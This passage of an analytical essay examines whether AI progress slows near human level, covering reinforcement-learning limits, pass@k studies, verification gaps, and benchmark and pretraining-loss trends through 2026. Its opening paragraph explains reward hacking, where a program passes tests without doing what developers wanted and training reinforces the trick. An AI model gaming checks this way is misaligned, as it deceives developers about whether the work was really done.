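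But success may be too rare for the model to learn from. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain a success less than 0.1% of the time. Graders that score intermediate steps give the model more to learn from, though *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes that they also use computing power when they are models themselves. The grader may also be wrong. If a program passes the tests without doing what the developer wanted, it still gets the full score, and training reinforces the trick it used. This is known as reward hacking. Many tasks also have no automatic grader. Yang and colleagues mention creative writing and complicated work by agents, where several outcomes may be acceptable.

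### Amplification and distillation

Amplification and distillation, which Kosoy and her respondent debated, turn a model's slow answers into training data. For example, a model might write a hundred long solutions to a problem, and developers could train a new model on the best ones. AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way. Its network learned to immediately pick moves it had previously needed a search to find.

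Ordinary distillation copies a stronger model, so the stronger model limits what the new one can learn. A developer with the best model in the world has no stronger model to copy, so it has to make a better teacher out of the model it already has by giving it more time or more attempts. This could take a model past human ability if the work it produces this way is better than the best human work. But if there is no way to tell which attempt is best, most of the extra work is wasted.

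### Can a model check answers better than it can produce them?

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains by checking its own answers. Let $J(f)$ be the average score of answers from model $f$, and let $f_g$ be the answers that remain after a verifier $g$ has filtered them. The generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 36 correct ones and 18 wrong ones. Two thirds of the accepted answers are therefore correct, and the gap between that share and the original 40% is about 27 percentage points. A verifier that accepted half of the answers at random would leave the share at 40%, so the gap would be zero.

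The researchers sampled 128 answers to each question from models of several families and asked the models to judge the answers. These are the results for three models in the Qwen-2 family, each judging its own answers:

| Parameters | Trivia: correct | Trivia: gap (points) | Sudoku: correct | Sudoku: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.04 | 0.6% | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.79 | 2.1% | −0.07 |
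| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.28 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Models gained almost nothing from checking their own trivia answers, because checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. A small sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models benefited from this. On school mathematics, medium-sized and large models usually gained from checking. With some ways of checking, the gain as a share of the possible improvement also grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining. The ability to check answers therefore seems to come partly from pretraining too.

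Repeating the process helped only briefly. On school mathematics, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it shrank about as fast for larger models. This may be because, if the new model learns to produce exactly the answers the verifier accepted, the same verifier will accept everything it writes. In the example above, that includes the third of its answers that are wrong. Song and colleagues also found that the models' answers became less varied, possibly because the verifier rejected unusual correct answers.

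When one model answered and another judged, the gap grew with the judge's ability and shrank with the answering model's, because a more capable model's mistakes were harder to spot. If the same is true of human graders, their judgements will help less as models improve beyond them. A proof checker doesn't have this problem, since its accuracy doesn't depend on how clever the proof is.

The exact numbers are out of date, because these models had little or no training in long reasoning and could write at most 512 tokens per answer. But newer models still need a source of information to improve, and their own judgement can provide only a limited amount.

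### Tasks and graders made by AI

Reinforcement learning also uses up problems, because a model that always succeeds on a problem learns nothing more from it. One remedy is to combine old problems into new ones. For example, a problem that asks how many primes there are below 20 can be joined to one that asks for the area of a square, with the first answer, 8, as the side. A program can still check the final answer, 64. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on such pairs also helped models with chains of three problems.

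In more ambitious systems, one model invents tasks that another can only just solve, or builds simulated environments. AI can also do the grading. One method rewards a model for giving the answer that most of its own attempts agree on. This needs no human answer key, but it reinforces any mistake that most attempts share.

Yang and colleagues arrange these methods on a ladder, from people judging every answer to models, tasks and graders developing together without further human input. They describe the top of the ladder as an idealised case. The tasks might become repetitive or impossible, and simulated environments might differ from the real thing. The models and graders could also adapt to one another, so scores rise while performance on independent tests stays flat or falls.

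Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has a more basic objection to artificial data. He thinks any simulation captures only a microscopic part of the world, according to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is "a big mistake"*. He adds that somebody has to decide which artificial data to generate, so the process still depends on human judgement. This objection is weaker in mathematics, where a generated problem is as real as any other, than in medicine or business.

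### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

If training can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes, perhaps reinforcement learning just makes existing ability reliable. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts. Its pass@k is the share of problems it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a single problem on which each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

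Suppose a model before reinforcement learning, called the base model, succeeds 10% of the time on one problem and 2% of the time on another. Across the two problems, its pass@1 is 6% and its pass@256 is above 99%. If reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 40% while pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is far more useful on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

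*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On the Minerva test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

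Base models might have guessed some answers. Answers on AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems in school mathematics and for five of six on AIME. It is also very hard to write a program that passes a full set of tests by luck.

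Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve. But a model trained on worked solutions from a stronger model beat its base model at every $k$.

*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, concludes instead that prolonged reinforcement learning widens the range of problems a model can solve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, report results that fit both papers. Training most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics, but it raised both on BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved. They say this agrees with ProRL, where substantial gains also tended to come on tasks the base model did badly on.

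Two other studies used AIME problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of a solution reinforcement learning had changed. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether pass@k falls because developers train for too long on problems the model can already solve.

| Experiment | One attempt, before and after | Many attempts, before and after |
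|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% (1,024 attempts) |
| Zhang and colleagues, AIME 2022–2025 | 10.3% → 19.8% | 61.6% → 61.4% (256 attempts) |
| Chen and colleagues, AIME 2025, GRPO | 7.4% → 10.8% | 53.3% → 46.7% (256 attempts) |
| Chen and colleagues, AIME 2025, their own method | 7.4% → 9.9% | 53.3% → 63.3% (256 attempts) |

Chen and colleagues point out that a model that solves a problem one time in eight is practically certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts, which is what pass@256 measures. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower pass@256 on other problems. In one run, training for 20 passes through the data instead of five raised average pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, from 37.3% to 37.7% on two tests, but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some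 problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number that it had solved at least once were no longer solved.

The method concentrates on problems where all or nearly all attempts have failed. Even when there is no success to reinforce, training can make the failed attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for attempts the model would rarely have made. The improvement on AIME 2025 was only three more problems out of 30, and on the other three tests, pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model. These results are better evidence that developers can avoid losing ability than that they can add much of it.

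Zhang and colleagues found that most of their model's improvement from training depended on a small share of its token choices. They let the base model write each solution but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Making the base model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35%. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, more than the trained model, although its lead over the base model could have been chance. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly finds that reinforcement learning changed what models wrote but not how they represented arithmetic errors internally.

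### When can a model learn something new?

With invented tasks, researchers can control what a model knows beforehand. In a 2025 experiment, Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions, $f$ and $g$, but never showed them the combination $f(g(x))$. The models learned to combine the two through reinforcement learning. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar result, with the trained model keeping its lead at large $k$, provided it had learned the component skills first.

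*Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, found that reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought no improvement, even though its models could solve the parts separately. But when the earlier training had included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer chains.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. If a model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them common. If it has every component skill but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning can teach it to do so, provided it succeeds often enough to get some reward. If it lacks a component skill, it probably needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some had mastered every component but failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked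 examples combining the skills was enough for them to start improving.

Earlier training also affects the result. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model and raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Its explanation is that models already trained on worked solutions to the same questions have less to discover.

The evidence as of late 2026 suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes models reliable at what they can already do, and adds new ability when success is rare but not too rare. The experiments used fairly small models, so we can't infer from them what the largest developers gain from much longer training.

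The distinction between amplifying existing abilities and creating new ones may matter less for progress beyond human level than the dispute suggests. Suppose a base model finds a proof that no person could find, but only once in a million attempts. It already has the ability by the pass@k standard, but hardly anyone could use it. Training that made such proofs routine would count as amplification, and would still produce a superhuman mathematician. The limit on amplification matters more if repeated training leaves the model with nothing new to find, as happened when Song and colleagues' models graded themselves.

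### How much does a graded attempt teach?

A grade of pass or fail contains very little information. If attempts succeed with probability $p$, the average information in a grade is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Learning whether an attempt succeeded gives the model at most one bit of information, when half of the attempts succeed. At one success in a thousand, it gives about 0.011 bits, so the model needs nearly 90 attempts to get a single bit. Each attempt may run to 10,000 tokens. If human text contained just one bit of new information per token, the model could get up to 10,000 bits from reading that many tokens. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls RL extremely inefficient mainly for this reason.

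The comparison exaggerates the practical disadvantage. Much of the information in text concerns wording that doesn't affect whether an answer is right, whereas a grade directly measures whether it is right. If most of the gain comes from a few choices, as Zhang and colleagues found, a model may need little information to improve.

### Longer training or longer thinking?

Developers can also get better answers by letting a model write more reasoning before it answers. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares this with reinforcement learning, using OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models. It finds that using 10,000 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning typically brings the same gain as using 100 times as much for reasoning. In OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, 100 times as much computing power for reasoning raised the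 AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.

Reinforcement learning was cheap to scale up at first because it started so small. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by only 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Some developers have probably reached that point, since Genewein and colleagues report that the later training stages have begun to use more computing power than pretraining. Ord therefore expects most further gains from reinforcement learning to require models to think for much longer. Developers would pay for that extra thinking every time someone uses the model, not just once as they do for training.

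Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that longer thinking is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve that way, but notes that reinforcement learning can also let a model solve tasks that no amount of thinking would have solved before. It also argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so answers that are expensive now may become cheaper. There is little public data on how reinforcement learning scales, and developers have probably made it more efficient since the models Ord studied.

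I would put most weight on that last point, because Ord's ratio describes a few models from one company.

### Returns to more reinforcement learning

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), known as ScaleRL, found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as developers add computing power. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the formula:

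$$r_C = r_0 + \frac{A - r_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $r_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling, $C$ is the computing power used, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount that produces half of the total gain, and $B$ controls how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and $B$ is 1. Increasing computing power from a tenth of $C_{\text{mid}}$ to $C_{\text{mid}}$ raises the score from 23.6% to 40%. The next tenfold increase raises it to 56.4%, and the one after that only to 59.6%.

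This ceiling has no particular connection to human level, and developers can raise it by changing the model or the training method. In the ScaleRL experiments, which took more than 400,000 GPU hours according to the survey, a larger model overtook a smaller one after a sixth as much reinforcement learning. So performance can level off within a single training run while still improving from one model to the next.

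Developers can partly predict these returns. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size and training settings change predictably with computing power, so small runs should help developers plan large ones. But Cheng and colleagues found that curves fitted early in training predicted later results better for some subjects and mixes of training problems than for others.

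In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They pretrained models on human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total computing power grew. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes led the model to correct moves it had almost never produced before, though it also reinforced wrong ones.

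### Is human data running out?

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data is running out as a source of gains. They expect a new generation of agents to reach superhuman ability by learning "predominantly from experience", meaning from the results of their own actions. Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, has also argued in a talk reported by Physics World that giving AI the knowledge people already have doesn't show how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

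Shen and colleagues reply that language models can't yet learn from experience alone. As in StarCraft, a model that started from scratch would almost never earn a reward. In their experiments, models with better pretraining did better after reinforcement learning, and those trained on more human games improved faster during that training. They found the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model they pretrained on mathematical text.

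These results are compatible with most of what Silver and Sutton claim, since a system that learns predominantly from experience can still start from human data. The growing share for reinforcement learning in the chess experiments supports their claims. It is harder to say how long improving that start will remain worthwhile. The rapid fall in OpenAI's prediction loss in 2026 shows that gains from prediction had not run out by then, but not how much of the improvement came from human text and how much from better algorithms or machine-written data.

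## Did the progress of language models bend as they neared human level?

Language models are the most direct test of the imitation view, because they learned mainly by copying people and gained a strong second training signal only as they approached expert level on some tasks. But most of the evidence is test scores, which often level off near the human score even when models keep improving.

### Scores that flatten by themselves

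Scores on a test with a maximum mark must level off eventually, and the maximum is often close to what good experts get. Mistakes in the answer key, such as the wrong labels in ImageNet, lower the achievable score further. Tests of knowledge are also limited by what their writers know, because somebody has to write each question and know the answer. Such a test can show that a model knows as much as the people who wrote it, but not that it knows more.

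Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools. The score rose by 66 points in about 22 months and can rise by only another 26.

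Over the same period, the odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one) rose 33-fold, from 0.087 to 2.9. Suppose that the odds rose at a steady rate and continue to do so. That assumption gives the second and fourth rows of this table:

| Date | Score | Points gained | Odds | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8% | | 0.087 | |
| December 2025 (assumed) | 33% | 25 | 0.50 | 28% |
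| November 2026 | 74% | 41 | 2.9 | 61% |
| October 2027 (assumed) | 94% | 20 | 16.5 | 78% |

Progress on this exam could be slowing down, holding steady or speeding up, depending on what the vertical axis measures. The score gains half as many points in the last step as in the step before, which looks like a bend. The odds of a correct answer rise by the same factor at each step, however, and each step removes a larger share of the remaining errors than the one before. The results don't show which of these measures is closest to ability.

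A bend near human level would therefore be more convincing on a measure with no maximum nearby, and even more convincing if progress on several measures with different scales slowed together.

### The disappointment of late 2024

The best-known evidence for a slowdown came from employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reported that in late 2024 they told several publications their next models were falling short of expectations. The companies were shifting their focus from pretraining to fine-tuning and to letting models work through several steps before answering. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* noted that for a year the leading developers had released small models that performed surprisingly well, but no bigger models dramatically better than existing ones.

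In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Toby Ord said that the curve had "kinked" between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-4.5 (February 2025). GPT-4.5 had used ten times as much computing power as GPT-4, and OpenAI was reportedly disappointed with the result. As further evidence, Ord pointed out that OpenAI had presented GPT-4 as a breakthrough, but released GPT-4.5 quietly, said it was not a frontier model and soon announced that it would retire it. He added that the real curve is difficult to measure and that not everyone agrees with him.

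Some of the disappointment may have come from expecting too much. Ord says in the same interview that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much computing power. At that rate, ten times as much removes only 11% of the error, and a hundred times as much removes 21%. By his estimate, computing power grew about a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4.5 was half a step, or about tenfold, so people who compared it with the earlier steps would have been disappointed even if the relationship between computing power and error had not changed.

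OpenAI later published pretraining losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news, and about 0.876 for GPT-4.5, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). This means that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40% and GPT-4.5 about 42%, so the larger pretraining run made a better predictor. We would need to know how much computing power each model used to tell whether the improvement was smaller than the increase in computing power should have brought. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, argues that pretraining kept improving while reinforcement learning got the attention, but he too would like to see the losses plotted against training computation.

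OpenAI didn't build on GPT-4.5 straight away. Its reasoning model o3, released two months later, had a loss of about 0.902, almost the same as GPT-4o's in 2024. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

This apparent stall in imitation was at least partly a choice. OpenAI built its next models on weaker predictors than GPT-4.5, presumably because GPT-4.5 was expensive to run and reinforcement learning brought more improvement for the money.

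OpenAI also changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, which could hide some improvement between those two models. The change wouldn't explain why the loss stayed nearly flat from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

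In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to get better at working through a problem before answering. Two measures with no maximum near human level cover the periods before and after this release.

One comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. It gives models tasks that people have also attempted and rates each task by how long it took the people who succeeded. It then fits a curve like this to each model's results:

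$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 40 hours and $\beta = 1$, a model would complete 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks.

METR originally estimated that time horizons double every 7 months, which makes them 3.3 times longer each year. It suspected that progress had sped up in 2024, but had only six data points for this. *METR Time Horizons* reports that a later update confirmed the change. Among newer models the horizon doubled about every 3.5 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. Going from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks would take about three years at the old rate and a little over a year and a half at the new one.

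*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, is METR's most recent update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. On this measure, progress sped up in 2024 and has stayed at about the new rate since.

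The rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. METR had treated those times as exact, even though some tasks had only a few human attempts and METR had to estimate the times for others because no attempt had succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

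An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole curve up or down without changing its slope. At the current rate, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would affect the slope. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical worker, and recent progress would look slower than it was.

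Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that work inside AI companies looks very different. He compares data from OpenAI and Google with estimates of METR horizons that others extrapolated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The gap itself isn't evidence of a bend, since real work could be harder by a constant factor. Growth is more relevant, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the difference persists, METR's curve overstates how fast AI is improving at real work.

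Human level is also hard to place on METR's scale. The people who supplied the times failed at some of the tasks, so they would have limited horizons too. The curve is good evidence that progress didn't slow as models went from short tasks to week-long ones, but it has no single point at which AI passes people.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses the idea behind intelligence tests, estimating how able each model is and how hard each test is from the same set of results. For a similar index of mathematics tests, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly as

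$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If $a_j$ is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Each extra unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. Shrinking gains on a test can therefore correspond to steady gains in ability. Easy tests stop mattering as models outgrow them, and harder ones take over.

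This avoids the ceiling but not the problem of the axis. The formula determines how far apart the abilities are, so the step from 130 to 140 may not be the same amount of improvement as the step from 150 to 160. The index also has no human score.

Epoch AI finds that the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, while the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, GPT-4.5 scored 138 in February 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026.

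The individual scores make the date of the change less certain. A year after GPT-4, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 0.3 points higher. Non-reasoning models then gained 11 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, almost as fast as reasoning models did later. So progress may have picked up in early 2024, several months before the first reasoning model. Developers may by then have been using more reinforcement learning without calling the results reasoning models. But GPT-4's score could be wrong by about five points, which is enough to create or remove the flat year after GPT-4.

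The top score flattened again recently, rising by less than one point from late April to early August 2026, when the trend would have added nearly four. The margins of error are about three points on either side, and similar gaps occurred earlier without a lasting slowdown.

To test more formally whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each predicted later results. On three measures (the index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index), the best description was one straight line for non-reasoning models and a steeper one for reasoning models. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

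The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Its scores fitted a single straight line, though Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work. The steady trend is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration elsewhere. It is also some evidence against the imitation view, because progress didn't slow down even where reinforcement learning apparently helped least.

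The three measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still did worse than people at some of METR's tasks that require judgement. The three measures may also share an error, because developers choose what to train for partly by looking at benchmarks, and benchmark builders choose tasks that current models can almost do. If either practice changed in 2024, all three could have sped up without an equal change in general ability.

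### Prediction improves again

In 2026, pretraining itself started to improve quickly. In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to these losses and put the break in February 2026, after which the loss fell about seven times as fast. METR's range for this speedup is four to ten times, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

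Most of the fall before 2026 happened between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The slow earlier line therefore averages one early drop with a long period of little change, which makes the contrast with 2026 even sharper.

According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. The blog doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a fairly small amount of text. The losses also come from tests on one company's code. Anthropic responded in December by publishing its own losses, but oaoage points out that each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes but not the values.

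Anthropic's figures include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored considerably higher on Anthropic's index of ability than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The flat stretch in Epoch AI's scores in mid-2026 therefore looks more like a gap between releases than the start of a plateau.

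Loss and ability often moved separately. Anthropic's response compares the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on its index, which it calls AECI. oaoage lists these figures, and the last column adds Epoch AI's scores for the same models:

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
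| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

The two indexes agree to within two points, so the pattern doesn't depend on which one we use. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o and scored about 10 points higher. o1 predicted text no better than GPT-4o but scored about 15 points higher, and o3 gained another 4 to 7 points with almost no change in loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital.

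GPT-4.5 was therefore disappointing mainly by comparison. It scored higher on Epoch AI's index than any earlier non-reasoning model, but a reasoning model released two months before it had scored 5 points higher still.

We can also estimate how much of the improvement didn't come from pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. Among reasoning models built from pretrained models with the same loss, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. This suggests that about half of the progress came from later training and longer reasoning, and half from better prediction. Ivanov doesn't know whether this applies to the leading companies. The losses of OpenAI's models suggest that, until late 2025, much more than half of its progress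 came from sources other than pretraining.

By late 2026, progress on four measures had sped up, starting on different dates. The figure for Anthropic's index is METR's estimate, reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier rate | Later rate | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 3.6 months | 2024 |
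| Epoch's index | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | September 2024 |
| Anthropic's index | | 1.9 times the earlier rate | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falls 0.022 a year | Falls 0.156 a year | February 2026 |

In the last two rows, prediction sped up far more than ability did, and Radar Digital reports that researchers don't agree on why. Perhaps a given fall in loss doesn't always bring the same gain in ability. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration on Anthropic's index by helping with research, but EconoTimes notes that METR had no decisive evidence.

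### What caused the slowdown in pretraining?

Progress on these measures never slowed for long as models approached and passed human experts at more tasks. The only slowdown that nearness to human level might explain lasted from 2023 to late 2025, when OpenAI's main models hardly got better at predicting text. A shortage of good text could also explain it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, suggested that companies had already used up the good books and Wikipedia.

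These explanations predict different patterns across skills. If models lacked text, progress from pretraining should have slowed in most subjects at about the same time, and most of all where people have written little. If models were running out of human ability to copy, progress on each skill should have slowed as models neared the level of the people who wrote about it, which would happen years apart for different skills.

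To tell which happened, we would need a series of increasingly large models trained by imitation alone and tested on many skills for which we know the human level. The leading companies have stopped producing anything close to that. Epoch AI's list of record-setting non-reasoning models ends with GPT-4.5, and later models combine prediction with large amounts of reinforcement learning. The training signal changed at about the same time as pretraining slowed, so we can't separate their effects on the scores.

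The timing is evidence against nearness to human ability as the main cause. Pretraining disappointed developers in late 2024, when the best model would soon score 8% on Humanity's Last Exam. Specialists wrote the exam's questions, so models still had a great deal of human knowledge to learn to use. The loss also fell faster than ever in 2026, when models were more capable. If nearness to human ability had made prediction level off, prediction should have stayed level or got worse as models improved.

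A defender of the imitation view could reply in two ways. They could say that developers may have found something better than human text to train on, such as text written by AI, in which case the improvement in 2026 was no longer imitation of people. The companies haven't said enough about their data to rule this out. The defender could also say that lower loss alone doesn't guarantee superhuman answers, and that reinforcement learning turned better prediction into ability. With either reply, the defender accepts that progress continued and attributes it to something other than copying people.

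### Which predictions came true?

In 2023, Cotton-Barratt predicted that the trend from scaling up imitation would break near the best human performance, and that other sources of progress would take over but would probably be slower. He was right that other sources would take over, though they did so somewhat earlier than he expected, while models were still well below the best people at many tasks. But progress on Epoch's index became more than twice as fast.

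Kosoy's imitation plateau, a period in which AI automates a lot of work but improves little, had not happened by late 2026. It could still come, since she expected imitation to stop yielding progress before AI could do the long, open-ended thinking of a competent AI researcher. In METR's update, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. This could be an early sign of the limit she described, or just a skill that models haven't learned yet.

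Bostrom's prediction that progress would not slow down at human level fits the curves best, but that doesn't show he was right about the reason. Progress continued after developers changed how they trained their models, and nobody knows what the curves would have looked like if they had only made pretraining larger. Supporters of the arbitrary-point view can answer that developers always change methods when one stops producing gains, as chess programmers did with faster hardware and better programs, so the change of method is part of the trend.

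Measuring all of these rates against time could also hide a bend. Reinforcement learning was cheap to scale up at first, so it may have added a one-off burst of progress. METR's latest doubling time suggests that the burst had not faded by November 2026.

At Anthropic, at least, progress didn't depend on ever larger training runs. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the best, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and Radar Digital reports that Kaplan credits better algorithms. That makes a hidden slowdown relative to raw training computation less likely. But it is little evidence either way about progress relative to effective compute, which is where a bend would be most likely if the imitation view were right.

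## Do fields with checkable answers pass human level more smoothly than others?

The overall curves can't show whether language models kept improving because human level is arbitrary or because reinforcement learning took over from imitation in time. Comparing fields may help, because reinforcement learning on checkable answers suits some fields much better than others. If the training signal is what matters, AI should pass the best humans in mathematics without slowing but linger near expert level in work that only people can grade, such as writing or management. If human level is arbitrary in every field, progress should look much the same in both kinds of work.

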